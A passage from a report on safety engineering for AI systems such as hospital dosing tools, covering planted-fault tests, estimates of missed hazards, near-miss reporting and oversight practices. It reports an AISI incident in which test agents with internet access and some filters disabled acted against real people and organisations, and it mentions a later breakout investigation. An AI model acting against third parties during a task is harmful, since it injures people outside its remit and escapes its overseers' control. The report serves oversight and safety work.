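| System safety engineers | Write the plan for replacing the model before the product is approved | Judging how far a sample of a model's answers can be trusted | Experts' time to mark the test cases |
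| Deployers' staff | Report near misses | Recognising a model's error when the answer looks plausible | Time away from patients or other work |
| Regulators | Judge replacement plans and pass on faults that may affect other industries | Enough knowledge of AI to see what a test would miss | Specialists whom AI companies also want to hire |

The engineers' costs are the easiest to spread across customers, because one builder can test a new version once for all of them. Each hospital then has to check only what is specific to it, such as its drug list and its pumps.

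The work asked of deployers is harder to justify to the people who do it. A nurse who reports a misread dose gets no immediate benefit, and most of the patients the report protects may be in other hospitals. Nurses are much more likely to report again if a report takes half a minute and they get a reply explaining what the builder changed. The hospital should also expect reports to rise when staff start to trust the system, which could look like a decline in safety.

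### Automating the hazard analysis

These jobs would still be too slow if people had to redo every hazard analysis by hand. McDermid and colleagues propose tools that put simulated deviations into a model, and suggest that general-purpose AI might help search for deviation classes, the general ways models go wrong.

A builder could start by replacing the model's answers with deliberately faulty ones and seeing what the rest of the system does. For example, it could send thousands of wrong doses to a simulated pump and count how many get past the pump's limit. That result doesn't depend on which model is in use, as long as real errors resemble the planted ones. When the developer replaces the model, the builder only has to measure how often the new version makes each kind of error.

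The invented figures below, for a million orders, show why it is worth separating the two measurements.

| Error | Share that gets past the pump's limit | Old version: errors made | Old version: past the limit | New version: errors made | New version: past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the right dose | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys | 100% | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
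| Total | | 1,020 | 21 | 560 | 60.5 |

The new version makes 45 percent fewer errors, but almost three times as many errors get past the pump's limit. A developer could truthfully announce a more accurate model, and the hospital would still be right to refuse it until someone had addressed the risk to kidney patients. The simulation doesn't include the nurse's checks, which the builder would have to test with real people.

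Planted faults only test for errors that someone thought to plant. An AI analyst might help, since it could read thousands of incident reports and propose new faults overnight. But if the analyst is the model under study, or a closely related one, it may overlook the situations that the model misunderstands.

A builder can estimate how many hazards an analysis has missed by borrowing a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose engineers find 40 hazards and an AI model finds 60, with 30 on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80. Together they found 70, so about 10 would still be missing.

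Now suppose the builder saves money by replacing the engineers with a second AI model. The models find 60 and 55 hazards, with 50 on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 66. Together they have found 65, so the analysis looks almost complete, but they may have found the same easy hazards. The first estimate is also probably too low, because people and models both tend to find the easy ones, but the second could be badly wrong. A separate search by engineers is therefore worth keeping when a model does most of the work, and the engineers should finish it before they see the model's list.

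### Practices that have fallen behind

Upstream work also struggles to keep up with AI progress. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in October 2026 that this progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the model. A test just before release comes too late for those risks. The institute wants to develop better practices with the industry. These could later inform formal standards, but the institute does not seek to make them compulsory.

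AISI had learned about one such risk firsthand. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times in the summer of 2026, using several models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

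Safety engineers would recognise the problem. AISI was testing what the models could do, but the test was itself a system in a context of use that could harm people nearby. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

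Developers are borrowing from safety engineering too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and has so far published early guidelines.

Independent evaluators would also work inside frontier AI companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to giving such evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These assessments would focus on how developers use AI internally, so a hospital would learn little about doses from them.

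| Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approving planned changes to AI medical devices in advance | In use in the United States |
| Developers' reports of the most serious incidents | Required in California and the EU |
| Live monitoring of dangerous tests | In use at AISI |
| Outside investigation of a breakout | Tried after the Hugging Face breach, voluntarily and with a limited scope |
| AI help with hazard analysis | Tried in research studies |
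| Evaluators working inside developers | Promised, with the details still under discussion |
| Safety cases for training runs | Early guidelines |
| Compulsory near-miss reports and protection for those who make them | Proposed |
| Planted faults as a way to find a general-purpose model's deviation classes | Proposed |

A hospital can act before the proposals at the bottom of the table take effect. When it next renews the contract for its dosing tool, it can ask the builder to give notice of every model change, keep the old version available during a trial period, and pass reports of near misses to the developer. It can add the model's version number to its own error reports straight away.
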